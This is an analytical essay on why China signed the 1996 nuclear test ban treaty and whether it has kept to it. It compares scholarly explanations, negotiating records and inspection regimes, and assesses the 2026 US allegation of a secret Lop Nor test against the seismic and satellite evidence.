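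Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying any missile whose position it knows, independently of the others. It then has a 36 per cent chance of destroying all of a force of 20 missiles (0.95 to the power of 20), but practically no chance of destroying all of a force of 1,000. A country with 1,000 missiles can therefore let them be seen, while a country with 20 gains a great deal if the attacker suspects that even a few more are hidden.

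Wu thinks China could safely publish the rough size of its arsenal, and that announcing missile tests would even strengthen deterrence. He reports that most Chinese scholars think openness about intentions matters more than openness about weapons. They point out that the United States worries about North Korean nuclear weapons but not British ones. Western scholars answer that a government may be lying about its intentions and can change them much faster than its forces. This disagreement is why China could regard no first use as the most open nuclear policy in the world while American officials gave it little credit.

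Other countries without advanced intelligence systems had similar worries in Geneva, which suggests that China's position came more from relative weakness than from culture. Pakistan wanted binding assurances against espionage and said on-site inspections should be "rare and exceptional". Brazil complained that the draft lacked clear criteria for using data from outside the treaty's organisation.

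China was also less secretive in practice than its position in the talks implied. Wu writes that in the 1980s and 1990s American visitors saw almost all the facilities where China developed its nuclear weapons, as well as its test sites. China knew that some of them were intelligence officers but accepted this because relations were good. The exchanges ended after the Cox Report of 1999. China could choose its visitors and stop the visits at any time, whereas under the treaty other states could vote to send inspectors. In Geneva, China was perhaps objecting more to inspections it could not refuse than to foreigners seeing its sites.

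Wu also writes that the United States pressed for strong inspections in negotiating both the test ban and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, but its Senate then attached limits to inspections under the chemical treaty. The Chinese government and Chinese companies had been expected to resist inspectors but, in Wu's account, welcomed them. Chemical plants are less sensitive than nuclear sites, and no on-site inspection has taken place under the test ban, so this is weak evidence of how China would receive inspectors at Lop Nor. But it does suggest that experience with inspections can reduce a government's fear of them.

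### What China gave up and what it kept

Gallagher and Wu agree that the ban held back Chinese warheads, but they differ over why China's leaders could accept that. Gallagher sees signing as an act of restraint by leaders who thought a modest arsenal was enough and hoped the other powers were coming round to the same view. Wu thinks it makes more sense as a limited concession by a weaker state that kept the means to strengthen its forces further.

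China's bargaining favours Wu's explanation over Gallagher's. China dropped the article on no first use and the call for thorough disarmament, which came closest to the principles that Gallagher says it values most. It held out to the end over the number of votes needed for an inspection, which protected its secrecy. Its other firm demand, that every state able to test must join before the treaty took effect, fits either explanation, because it made the rule universal and also ensured that China would not be bound while India remained free to test.

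This comparison weakens Gallagher's position but does not refute it. The other four nuclear powers all opposed an article on no first use, so China might have lost the whole treaty by insisting on it, while four extra votes in the council were within reach. A government may give up what it values most if it has no chance of getting it. China also kept asking for no first use elsewhere. In a statement published by the CTBTO (2022), it was still urging countries to pledge no first use to create favourable conditions for the treaty to enter into force. Still, the choice China made in 1996 is better evidence of its priorities at the time than requests it could keep making without giving anything up.

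### Three decades of rejecting test bans

China long opposed test bans, even though on this explanation the treaty suited Chinese ideas about arms control. Gallagher traces the opposition to 1958, when the three states that then had nuclear weapons turned from general disarmament to negotiating a ban on tests alone. On her account, China objected to a ban that required nothing more of the superpowers, and it dropped the objection once they had begun to disarm.

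China's first signs of a softer position committed it to little. After the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a testing moratorium in 1985, China joined technical discussions on verifying a ban. But the United States was blocking negotiations, so China could say it was willing to take part without expecting talks to begin soon. When the US Congress changed American policy in 1992, China was still partway through its tests of lighter and safer warheads.

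Wu's account explains the same history more simply. China denounced a test ban when it had no bomb, avoided one while its warheads were immature, and accepted one once it had light warheads that worked. But the Cold War ended at nearly the same time as China's test programme reached its last stage, so the Chinese case alone cannot show which mattered more.

France, another late and smaller nuclear power, is a rough comparison. Jiang (2026) notes that it criticised the international nuclear order as strongly as China did when the NPT was being adopted. France also carried out a last series of tests before it accepted the ban. It had neither a no-first-use pledge nor a Chinese tradition of arms control, which suggests that being a latecomer explains a good part of what China did.

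China's old suspicion persisted after it signed. In the newspaper article *US can untie the nuclear knot*, Sha (2014) compared Chinese and US test totals and concluded that the "real intention" of the United States had always been to secure nuclear superiority. This could mean that China's negotiators never believed the superpowers were changing, although Sha was writing after years of disappointment and blamed much of the distrust on what the United States had done since 1996, above all its failure to ratify the treaty.

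Gallagher lists several such disappointments. China had wanted to work with American laboratories on maintaining warheads without tests, but Congress prevented it. India and Pakistan tested in 1998. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo, and later that year the Senate voted against the test ban treaty. In 2002 the United States left the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

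These events gave China good reason to reconsider the treaty if it had signed only because it hoped for a more cooperative world. Yet it has announced no test since 1996, and it kept promising to ratify once the United States did. Gallagher takes this as evidence that China honours its commitments even when it has incentives to break them. But she argues that China signed because it believed the other powers were changing, which cannot explain why it kept to the treaty after it stopped believing this.

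## Evidence that separates the explanations

Most of the facts about China's signature fit all three explanations, because within a few years China finished its main tests, came under heavy criticism and obtained a treaty it could accept. The explanations differ over how much China gave up by signing and why it signed. If Johnston is right, China's weapons experts should have thought it was giving up a lot, concern for its image should have decided the debate in Beijing, and China should have given way on other issues too when it had a large audience. If material interests decided the matter, the experts' objections should have faded as their tests succeeded, and China's conduct on other issues should depend on its material gains and losses, regardless of who is watching. If the treaty suited China's own approach to arms control, its leaders should have cared little about better warheads,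 and China should have accepted similar rules elsewhere while refusing to cut its arsenal.

### What the weapons experts thought they were losing

Xiangli Sun, a physicist at the Beijing institute that models and simulates China's warheads, concluded in *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy* (1997) that a ban would constrain China more than the other nuclear states. She compared how mature each state's programme was and how well each had prepared for the end of testing. Her conclusion supports Johnston's premise that signing reduced China's relative power.

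However, a state's nuclear weapons can fall further behind its rivals' and still do what the state needs them to do. Sun named three things that would reduce China's concerns: deeper cuts in the largest arsenals, a no-first-use commitment by all nuclear states, and continued adherence to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. These would have made it easier for a small force to deter an attack, or made an attack on China less likely, without improving China's warheads. Sun seems to have judged the ban mainly by its effect on China's ability to retaliate, as one would expect if Chinese experts shared the modest view of nuclear weapons that Gallagher attributes to them.

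In 1994, while the test ban talks were still under way, Chinese weapons scientists told a visiting American that they expected China to sign. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, made his first trip to China that March. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Du Xiangwan, a vice president of the academy that develops China's warheads, was certain China would sign, but only after a few more tests. In October, Hecker's hosts at the academy's main site in Mianyang said that the time left before signature was crucial. They were also working out how to maintain the arsenal without tests.

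Hecker published this account 32 years later, but he had written a white paper on his Chinese contacts in May 1994 and a trip report that autumn, so he did not have to rely on memory alone. His hosts had a motive to sound cooperative, because they wanted joint research with the American laboratories and the Clinton administration wanted China to sign. They may have exaggerated their certainty about the treaty, but they had no obvious reason to invent a need for more tests.

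Hecker's hosts told him that the remaining tests were for safety. That week, on 7 October, the academy exploded a device at Lop Nor, though Hecker did not know it at the time. According to Zhang, whose findings Hecker summarises, the test demonstrated the main principles of the second-generation warheads that later enabled China to build missiles carrying several warheads each.

But safety was also a real reason for testing. Hecker's team concluded in 1994 that China had apparently not yet put insensitive high explosives into its warheads. The warheads also seemed to lack one-point safety, which ensures that an accidental detonation at any single point in the explosive produces no significant nuclear yield. China claimed to have first demonstrated insensitive explosives in a nuclear device in its last test, on 29 July 1996.

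In June 1993 the weapons scientist Chen Xueyin cited these same explosives as the reason for a few more tests. Three years later, one day before the moratorium began, the laboratories got the result Chen had asked for. This timing fits two explanations equally well. China may have stopped because its programme had met its main aims, or its leaders may have set a deadline and the scientists fitted in their most important remaining test just before it.

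Another of Zhang's findings supports the deadline explanation. He concludes that China set off two devices at once on 8 June 1996, which is why he counts 46 tests and not 45, and Hecker finds the case convincing. A laboratory that can test again the next year has less need to fire two devices at once. This evidence is not conclusive, because American and Soviet laboratories also fired devices together when no ban was near. The end of China's warhead miniaturisation programme is also ambiguous. NDU Press lists Xue Bencheng as chief engineer of the programme, which ran from 1990 to 1996, and it could have ended because the work was finished or because the treaty stopped it.

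At least one of the scientists still resented the treaty long after the tests ended. In 2002 Gregory Kulacki, of the American group Union of Concerned Scientists, heard a leading figure in China's test programme speak to colleagues at Sun's institute. Kulacki writes in *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* (2025) that the scientist argued the two superpowers had wanted the ban to lock in their advantage over China.

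In 1993, Chinese experts thought China would lose something under a test ban, and some still thought so in 2002. This is enough to reject the simplest material explanation, in which China gave up nothing. But by 1994 the laboratories were planning to work under a ban, provided it came after a few more tests. This makes it less plausible that the leaders overruled a weapons community that was fighting to keep China out of the treaty altogether.

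### A dispute about when to stop

In the debate that Gill and Medeiros reconstruct, opinion divided only partly along institutional lines. The laboratories and the military called China "not technically ready", while Sha Zukang and the Foreign Ministry argued for signature. But Zou Yunhua, a serving officer, called a ban inevitable, and Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, objected to the American terms.

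Gill and Medeiros cite Sun's paper for both the laboratories' objection and the benefits that supporters expected. In their account, the ministry argued only that China would gain in other ways, and did not dispute the laboratories' view of what China would lose by stopping tests.

The two sides did not quite contradict each other. The military's objection that China was "not technically ready" was about timing, and more tests could remove it, while the ministry was arguing about whether China should join the treaty at all. China gave both sides most of what they wanted by testing until the last possible moment and then signing. The military lost in the end, but by then it had received much of the time it had asked for.

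The leaders also seem to have felt that they owed the weapons community something. In its moratorium statement, the government praised the programme's workers, scientists and soldiers at length for their "indelible historical feats". Gill and Medeiros read this as an attempt to calm the people whose work was ending. They also think China's early demands on inspections and peaceful nuclear explosions probably served the military, by offering a possible way to keep testing and by slowing the talks.

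The record fits best with leaders who wanted warheads of a certain standard, gave the laboratories time to reach it and then gave up further improvements. Leaders who cared little for better warheads would have had less reason to go to this trouble, and those who wanted the best warheads China could build would not have stopped with a higher-yield design unfinished.

### Which argument won

The ministry appealed to both China's image and its national interest, and nobody has found a way to tell which appeal succeeded. Gill and Medeiros conclude only that prestige, image and relative gains in security can "in certain cases" prevail over narrow military and technical considerations. A general who listened to Sha may have cared about China's standing or the prospect of American and Russian cuts, or he may have agreed only because the tests were nearly done.

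An earlier dispute suggests that an appeal to China's image was not enough by itself. In 1988 China sold about 35 medium-range missiles to Saudi Arabia. The Foreign Ministry feared the effect on relations with other powers but could not stop the sale. Officials of the Chinese arms company Polytechnologies, which the army's general staff then controlled, dismissed such concerns. They argued that their main task was to raise money for China's modernisation, and that it was wrong to "sacrifice the number one mission for the sake of foreign affairs".

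By 1996 the foreign ministry had more expertise, many more governments were watching, and the weapons laboratories were close to finishing their tests. Any of these differences could explain why the ministry had more success with the test ban than with the missile sale. But the sale makes it hard to believe that China's leaders gave way whenever their diplomats warned about the country's reputation.

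Gill and Medeiros infer that China's leaders had accepted a treaty in principle by 1993. Hecker's account gives this some independent support, because a senior weapons official was certain two months after the talks began that China would sign. Gill and Medeiros also suggest that the leaders may have hoped to keep testing after 1996. Hecker describes scientists at Mianyang preparing in October 1994 for a future without tests, so they at least seem to have expected the halt to be real.

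If the leaders did decide in principle so early, the disputes of 1994 to 1996 were mostly about timing and terms, and an argument that won at that stage cannot explain the decision to join. The officials who spoke to Gill and Medeiros in 1997 may have remembered the later argument best because they had taken part in it.

### How much the interviews can bear

Gill and Medeiros base their account of Sha's role on interviews held seven months after China signed, and they do not give the interviewees' names or positions. Sun's paper appeared two months later. Hecker recalls that Sun was a master's student at the institute in 1994. She was therefore well placed to hear what weapons scientists were saying, but she probably did not attend the meetings where the leaders decided.

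Other researchers worked under the same limits. In *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, Medeiros (2002) thanks dozens of Chinese scholars and officials but explains that he cannot name them for reasons of discretion. Johnston's interviewees were also anonymous. China's arms control community was small in the 1990s, and the foreigners who studied it knew one another; Medeiros thanks both Gill and Johnston. All of these researchers may well have talked to some of the same people. If so, their agreement that image mattered is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent.

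Two well-informed accounts of the Saudi missile sale disagree about what China's Foreign Ministry wanted, though both indicate that it did not get its way. According to Gill and Medeiros, a study by John Lewis, Hua Di and Xue Litai found that the ministry opposed the sale. Lu Ning, a former ministry official, later wrote that the ministry had supported it and had only tried to alter the deal to limit the diplomatic damage, until higher officials overruled it. A reconstruction of the test ban debate could contain an equally large mistake.

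*The Minimum Means of Reprisal*, a dissertation on Chinese nuclear policy, calls the leadership's inner deliberations "only barely perceptible" and looks instead for patterns in China's defence spending, deployments and arms control behaviour. That seems the right approach. Interviews can establish that officials disagreed, roughly who took which position, and which arguments they used. Other occasions on which foreign governments pressed China to accept a limit are more useful for finding out which considerations actually shaped its decisions.

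### Where China gave way and where it refused

The table lists nine such cases. The cost column describes what each demand would have required of China, and the audience column who supported it when China had to respond. Neither column depends on what China then did, so the comparison is not circular.

| Case | Cost to China | Audience | Inducement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, 1992 | Low: China kept its weapons and could go on testing, but took on duties over nuclear exports | Most states, including more and more developing countries | No known bargain; Japan had pressed the issue | Joined |
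| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Moderate: inspections of chemical plants | Broad, including the United States | Early members could join the executive council | Ratified and admitted inspectors |
| Landmine protocol, 1996 | Moderate: new standards for mines that the army used and sold | Governments working within an existing convention, major powers included | None known | Accepted |
| Test ban, 1996 | High at first, lower after the last tests | 158 states in the UN vote, including the other nuclear powers | Japan froze grants; no proven side payment | Signed |
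| Limits on missile exports, 1991 to 2000 | Moderate: lost sales and influence | Mainly the United States | American sanctions, or the threat of them | Promised, but read narrowly |
| Ottawa landmine treaty, 1997 | High: giving up anti-personnel mines altogether | Many states and campaign groups, but not the United States or Russia | None known | Refused |
| Criticism over human rights, 1990s | High: less control over politics at home | Mainly Western governments and campaign groups | American threats over trade | Largely rejected |
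| Nuclear arms reductions of the US-Russian kind | High: cuts to a small arsenal | Limited: many states thought the superpowers should go first | None known | Refused |
| Treaty banning nuclear weapons, 2017 | Highest: giving up the whole arsenal | Most states without nuclear weapons, but no nuclear power | None known | Stayed out, with friendly words |

The two landmine agreements are the most closely matched cases, because they concerned the same weapon and the same army within two years. The 1996 protocol set standards to make mines less harmful to civilians. According to Ambrosetti, the burden fell on the Chinese army, which wanted to continue its profitable sales of mines, while the diplomats looked for compromises that would keep China from being blamed. The test ban debate had much the same division.

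The Ottawa treaty then grew out of dissatisfaction with those same talks. The process began at the review conference in Geneva in early 1996, when the old protocol was still the only international law specifically on anti-personnel mines (Rutherford 1999). This time China stayed out. *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova 2019) reports that the United States and Russia opposed the new treaty as well. *Norms without the great powers* (Bower 2015) lists it among several treaties of the period that other states made without the United States, China, India or Russia.

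Ambrosetti adds that the campaign for the Ottawa treaty took place largely outside the ordinary channels between governments, and that private organisations loudly pressed demands they considered morally beyond dispute. A government that cares about its standing among other governments can more easily ignore criticism from such organisations, which supports Johnston. But the Ottawa treaty also demanded much more than the protocol did, since it banned the weapon outright, so material interests can explain China's refusal just as well.

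China's conduct under the Chemical Weapons Convention counts against the idea that it will always put secrecy first. Medeiros (2001), in *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus*, reports that China ratified early enough to become a founding member of the inspecting organisation and take a seat on its executive council. By the end of 2000 it had allowed more than a dozen inspections, helped run two courses for inspectors and put a vice-premier in charge of implementation. A treaty can offer this kind of reward without any state paying for it, since joining early gives a government a say in how the organisation treats everyone.

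Material pressure from outside clearly drove China's promises on missile exports. Medeiros lists commitments in 1991, 1994 and 2000, each made after the United States imposed or threatened sanctions. China interpreted these promises narrowly, and Chinese firms kept supplying missile technology to Pakistan and Iran. The test ban did not follow a similar series of penalties and concessions, apart from Japan's freeze on grants, and China could not easily interpret its halt to testing so narrowly.

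Material pressure failed when China had enough to lose by giving in. In 1993 the United States made China's normal trading status depend on progress on human rights. It dropped the condition a year later, although China had conceded little. China also stayed out of nuclear arms reductions, and in 2000 Gill and Medeiros thought it might add conditions on the quality of weapons to its existing conditions on their number.

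The 2017 nuclear ban treaty is the hardest case for the view that China's stated principles drive its decisions. The treaty provided for the abolition that China had long called for, but China boycotted the talks. It was still the most responsive of the five recognised nuclear powers, according to APLN's *China and the Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* (2020). It was the only one of them that did not vote against starting the negotiations, and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said in March 2017 that China's own goal was "fundamentally in line with" their purpose. China seems to have wanted some credit from the developing countries that supported the treaty, but not enough to give up its arsenal. This fits Wu's account, in which China protects its modernisation, better than Gallagher's, in which China waits for others to adopt its principles.

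### Separating cost from audience

Every multilateral agreement that China accepted imposed a bearable burden and included other major powers. The agreements it refused would have imposed a heavy burden, and the major powers were mostly absent or divided. The table alone therefore cannot show whether China was responding to burdens or to audiences. Two imperfect cases help separate these explanations, because in each, one factor changed while the other stayed much the same.

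The first piece of evidence is China's accession to the NPT. The treaty never constrained China's own arsenal much, but China refused to join for two decades. Medeiros identifies two changes that came before the decision to join, one in its audience of developing countries and one in the superpowers' behaviour. These countries were dropping their objections to the treaty, so China could no longer claim to speak for them by staying outside. The United States and the Soviet Union had also begun to make real progress on arms control, which a senior Chinese military expert described as especially important in winning the military's support.

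The main change during the test ban talks was that China came to have less to lose by ending its tests. In December 1995 it voted against an immediate halt to testing, and by the end of July 1996 it had stopped. Much the same governments wanted a halt on both dates, although China was more isolated by the second. By then it had also carried out its last planned tests at Lop Nor, including the one that demonstrated insensitive explosives.

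The two cases suggest that China needed both a broad audience and a sacrifice it could bear. Joining the NPT would have required little sacrifice, but China stayed out while many developing countries still objected to the treaty. Even with a broad audience, it kept testing while it still had important tests to do. This reading is reasonable but not proven, because there are only two cases and something else also changed in each.

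The NPT case also suggests that the pressure of the mid-1990s may have mainly affected when China signed the test ban. China announced its accession to the NPT in August 1991 during a visit by Japan's prime minister, the first by the leader of a major industrial democracy since the Tiananmen crackdown left China isolated. Medeiros argues that isolation explains this timing but little more. The debate in Beijing had begun well before 1989, and by early 1990 China had decided to attend the treaty's review conference.

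Something similar probably happened with the test ban. The 1996 date came from the American and international timetable, and Chinese officials thought it artificial. China could agree by then because of the tests it had already completed. Without foreign pressure, it would probably have gone on to finish its higher-yield warhead. If other governments had insisted on a halt in 1994, China would probably have refused or stalled. China's view of nuclear weapons helps explain why its leaders could regard the results of 45 or 46 tests as enough.

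### The records that would decide it

The most useful evidence would show what happened in Beijing before China made its pledge of October 1993. If the leaders first asked the laboratories how many more tests they needed and how long those would take, the weapons programme shaped the date that China was willing to accept. Pressure from abroad shaped it if the leaders made the promise first and then told the laboratories to fit their work into the time left. The minutes of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, might show which happened. So might any report that the weapons academy sent to the leaders after the test of 29 July 1996, especially if the academy told them that the main aims had been met. Sha's briefing notes for the generals would show how much weight the ministry gave to China's image when no foreigners were present.

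These records remain closed, but some foreign ones are accessible. Hecker offers anyone who asks copies of the 1994 white paper and of a file on the first trip to China. Japanese and American files on the aid freeze and on talks with Beijing could reveal a side payment or make one seem even less likely.

More testimony is also emerging from China. Wei Shijie's *Youth in the Forbidden Zone*, one of the three books in Zhao's review, came out in Chinese in 2019. The Chinese sources that Zhang used cover the purpose of each test in far more detail than the leaders' reasons for ending testing. Two people who could have known more are Hu Side, who took over the weapons academy in early 1994, and Qian Shaojun, the general whom Gill and Medeiros call the military's leading voice on arms control. A memoir by either man describing what the leaders asked the laboratories in 1993, and what the laboratories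 answered, would be stronger evidence than all the anonymous interviews.

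## Whether China has kept to the limit since 1996

The Chinese records that could explain the 1993 decision are still closed, but China's conduct since it signed is also evidence of how much the commitment meant. China has announced no nuclear test since July 1996, but it has not ratified the CTBT, and American officials accuse it of testing in secret.

### Signed but not ratified

China had still not ratified the treaty in October 1999, three years after signing it, when the US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. The vote gave China a strong reason to keep waiting. According to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German foreign policy institute SWP, the objections included doubts that American weapons could be kept safe and reliable without tests and that a ban could be verified in China and Russia.

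About two weeks later Sha Zukang, by then head of arms control at the Foreign Ministry, told the state newspaper China Daily that China's ratification was "only a matter of time". AP's *China test ban treaty* (1999) reports that Sha gave no date but said American approval would "facilitate" ratification in China. Sha promised that until then China would not test or otherwise violate the treaty, and called this a "political commitment".

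China's legislature has still not ratified the treaty. Chinese officials can fairly point out that the US Senate hasn't approved it either, and that it cannot take effect without the United States. But Britain, France and Russia all ratified without waiting for the United States, so China could have done the same. By waiting, China avoided a firmer obligation than its main rival had accepted. This did not delay the treaty, since China's ratification alone could not have brought it into force. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, recalls that many expected the other holdouts to ratify one after another if the United States did.

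According to SWP, Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023 so that its legal position would match the American one. The three states with the largest arsenals have now all signed the treaty, but none is committed to it by ratification.

China's legal duty therefore comes from its signature. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. In September 2016 China and the other four recognised nuclear powers declared that any nuclear test explosion would defeat the test ban's object and purpose, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). A secret test would break this duty as well as China's own moratorium. But a signatory can end the duty more easily than a party can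 leave a treaty in force, and other states cannot yet request an inspection to check compliance.

### The American allegations

In August 2019 the US State Department wrote that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, notes that the department did not conclude that China had violated the treaty. The word "experiments" could cover subcritical work, which the treaty allows. The department gave the year but no dates, so outsiders had no particular event to look for in seismic records.

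The department's 2020 report mentioned that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to data from seismic sensors on its territory, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a briefing from a Polish institute. The Wall Street Journal took this report to mean that China might be secretly conducting very small tests. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* says this was not quite what the department wrote.

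The first direct accusation came on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a "yield producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said the Chinese military hid its tests because it knew that they violated China's commitments (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). Eleven days later another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, linked the alleged test to a seismic event of magnitude 2.75 near the Lop Nor test site.

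DiNanno was also arguing for a new agreement that included China. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired the day before his speech. He used the accusation to explain President Trump's October 2025 announcement that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. These aims are a reason to ask for evidence, though they do not make the accusation false.

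The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that American intelligence agencies believed China had carried out a series of very small nuclear tests at Lop Nor in recent years, according to a summary by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. The June 2020 event is still the only one for which American officials have given a date that outsiders can check.

On 11 February a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing pretexts to resume its own tests. He urged Washington to renew its commitment to the moratorium.

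Yue Yuan gave a fuller Chinese account in *Holding the line*, an opinion piece published in China Daily on 29 July 2026, thirty years after China announced its moratorium. Yue writes that China has observed the moratorium continuously, upheld the treaty's object and purpose, and advanced its domestic preparations to implement it. Yue presents this as proof of a stable and predictable nuclear policy. Yue also says China has carried out the fewest tests of the five recognised nuclear powers, although by the usual count Britain carried out just as many.

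### How seismologists identify a small explosion

An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in all directions, which produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce stronger shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. When many stations record a large event, seismologists can usually tell whether it was an explosion or an earthquake.

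Waves from a small event fade into the background noise before they reach most stations. If only one station detects them, seismologists cannot locate the source precisely, and they see the waves from only one direction. From some directions an earthquake can look much like an explosion. RCTWG (2026), a tsunami education group in northern California, gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for China's tests between 1990 and 1996. Magnitude is logarithmic, so the waves from a magnitude 2.75 event are roughly 140 times smaller than those from the weakest of these tests.

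Even if seismologists can show that an event was an explosion, it may not have been nuclear. Mining companies and weapons laboratories also set off large amounts of chemical explosive. Radioactive gases or particles would show that the explosion was nuclear, but a small one deep underground may release very little of either. Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding any from June 2020.

A state can make detection harder still by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity. A device packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it when it explodes. In a cavity, the hot gas expands before it reaches the walls and pushes on them less violently, so less of the energy becomes seismic waves. According to the National Research Council's 2012 report, which Liang cites, the largest reduction on record was by a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and the factor in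 hard rock would be 20 to 40. The Council added that a state could not be sure in advance how well its cavity would work.

### The record of 22 June 2020

On the day of DiNanno's speech, the CTBTO (2026) stated that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test. On 17 February, after Yeaw had named a magnitude, its executive secretary, Robert Floyd, said that the network had detected two very small events on the date of the alleged test, 12 seconds apart at 09:18 UTC (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below 500 tons, the yield above which the network can reliably identify a nuclear explosion, and the data were not enough to establish their cause. The two statements are compatible, but Osugi finds it unclear why Floyd did not mention the events in the first one.

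NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, examined the signal independently. It found relatively strong compressional waves, which would fit an explosion, but warned that an earthquake can produce the same pattern at a single station. It concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation. Osugi reports that only one station, in Kazakhstan, detected the events, and that NORSAR estimated their size as equivalent to 3 to 15 tons of TNT.

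SWP goes further than NORSAR or the CTBTO. It states that the signal came from beneath the Lop Nor site and matches neither an earthquake nor a typical mining blast. It explains the double signal as a nuclear explosion in a cavity, followed by the cavity's collapse.

The CTBTO's coordinates do not fit this explanation well. Osugi puts them more than 100 kilometres from the test site. The two points are also almost 60 kilometres apart, though an explosion and the collapse of its cavity would happen in the same place. Coordinates based on data from a single station could be wrong by that much, but then they cannot show that the event happened at the test site either.

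SWP also argues from the size of the explosion. It multiplies the State Department's estimate of 10 tons by the decoupling factor for rock and gets 200 to 400 tons. It concludes that an explosion this large was probably nuclear, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. The table repeats the calculation for the whole range of NORSAR's estimate.

| Yield the signal suggests | No cavity | Cavity in rock (factor 20 to 40) | Cavity in salt (factor 70) |
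|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tons | 3 tons | 60 to 120 tons | 210 tons |
| 10 tons | 10 tons | 200 to 400 tons | 700 tons |
| 15 tons | 15 tons | 300 to 600 tons | 1,050 tons |

The argument is partly circular. The yield is large only on the assumption that someone muffled the explosion, and the main reason to muffle an explosion is to hide a nuclear test. Without that assumption, the signal could have come from a chemical explosion of a few tons or from a small earthquake.

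Two other searches found no evidence of a test, although both came before Yeaw released the details. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist on nuclear testing at Middlebury College, told NPR he had seen no sign of one in public seismic data. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant changes. They point out that China could have tested elsewhere on the large site, or in a tunnel without leaving visible traces.

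How much weight the signal deserves depends on how American officials chose that date. If an intercepted message or a human source pointed them to 22 June 2020, then finding a small event near Lop Nor at the right time would be strong evidence. If they searched years of recordings for anything suspicious, they would probably have found an ambiguous signal even if China had not tested. Yeaw declined to say whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic data, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). In mid-February, PISM noted that no other government had confirmed the allegation.

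The public evidence neither shows nor rules out that China carried out a nuclear test that day. China could help settle the question by releasing recordings from its own earthquake stations in the region. SWP thinks China's failure to offer a convincing explanation makes the accusation more credible. That is partly fair, but a government that had not tested might also have no explanation for such a small event.

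An inspection might not have settled the matter even if the treaty had been in force. The treaty's protocol limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 kilometres across, so a single inspection could not have covered both points the CTBTO gave. Inspectors would also have had to arrive quickly, because the radioactive gases that give the best evidence of a nuclear test decay within weeks or months.

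### What China could learn from a small test

China has more reason to test than the United States does. SWP argues that Chinese scientists have less confidence in their warheads because they tested so little and measured the results with cruder instruments.

How much a state could learn from a secret test depends on the test's size. According to the 2012 report that Liang cites, explosions of less than 100 tons help mainly with safety and with simple low-yield weapons. Between 100 tons and one kiloton, a state could improve its implosion designs, validate some untested ones and try out compact weapons. A test barely above zero yield would be of little use except for improving safety and correcting computer models.

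SWP considers 200 to 400 tons too much for a safety test and thinks work on small tactical warheads is more likely, perhaps for a war over Taiwan. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that China might instead have been studying how to detect other countries' muffled tests, or that a safety test might have gone wrong. In 1957 an American safety test called Coulomb-C unexpectedly yielded 500 tons and forced an evacuation of part of the Nevada site.

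Lewis told NPR that China and Russia may read the treaty as permitting very small nuclear chain reactions, because it does not define a nuclear explosion. China would find that reading hard to defend, since it asked for a zero-yield ban during the negotiations. If the Chinese military knew it was breaking its commitments, as DiNanno claims, this would not be an honest difference of interpretation.

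China has expanded the Lop Nor site in recent years. SWP reports that satellite images from 2020 to 2024 show new roads, power lines, tunnels and stores for high explosives, and that the United States and Russia have done similar work at their own sites. Such facilities can be used for secret tests, but also for subcritical experiments or for preparing to resume testing.

### The talks of 2026

On 24 September 2026, the day Xi Jinping visited the White House, the Wall Street Journal reported that American and Chinese officials had been discussing the allegations in private. They had met on the margins of international meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, according to *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (Williams, 2026). The Americans pressed for a response, and the Chinese denied the accusations. Говорит Москва, a Moscow radio station that also summarised the Journal's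 story, reported that the two sides had agreed to meet again in October. The talks were about reducing risks and finding new ways to verify compliance, not negotiating an arms control treaty.

On 6 October CNN reported that the United States and China had been discussing visits to each other's nuclear facilities. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cites CNN's source as saying that China raised the idea first. Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) puts more emphasis on the Trump administration, which it describes as "pushing" for the visits. The discussions covered American national laboratories, their Chinese counterparts and possibly the test sites. They were informal, and China had not commented publicly by the next day, according to *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网). Guancha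 describes the idea as a way to build trust and stresses that China still refuses to join nuclear disarmament talks with the United States and Russia.

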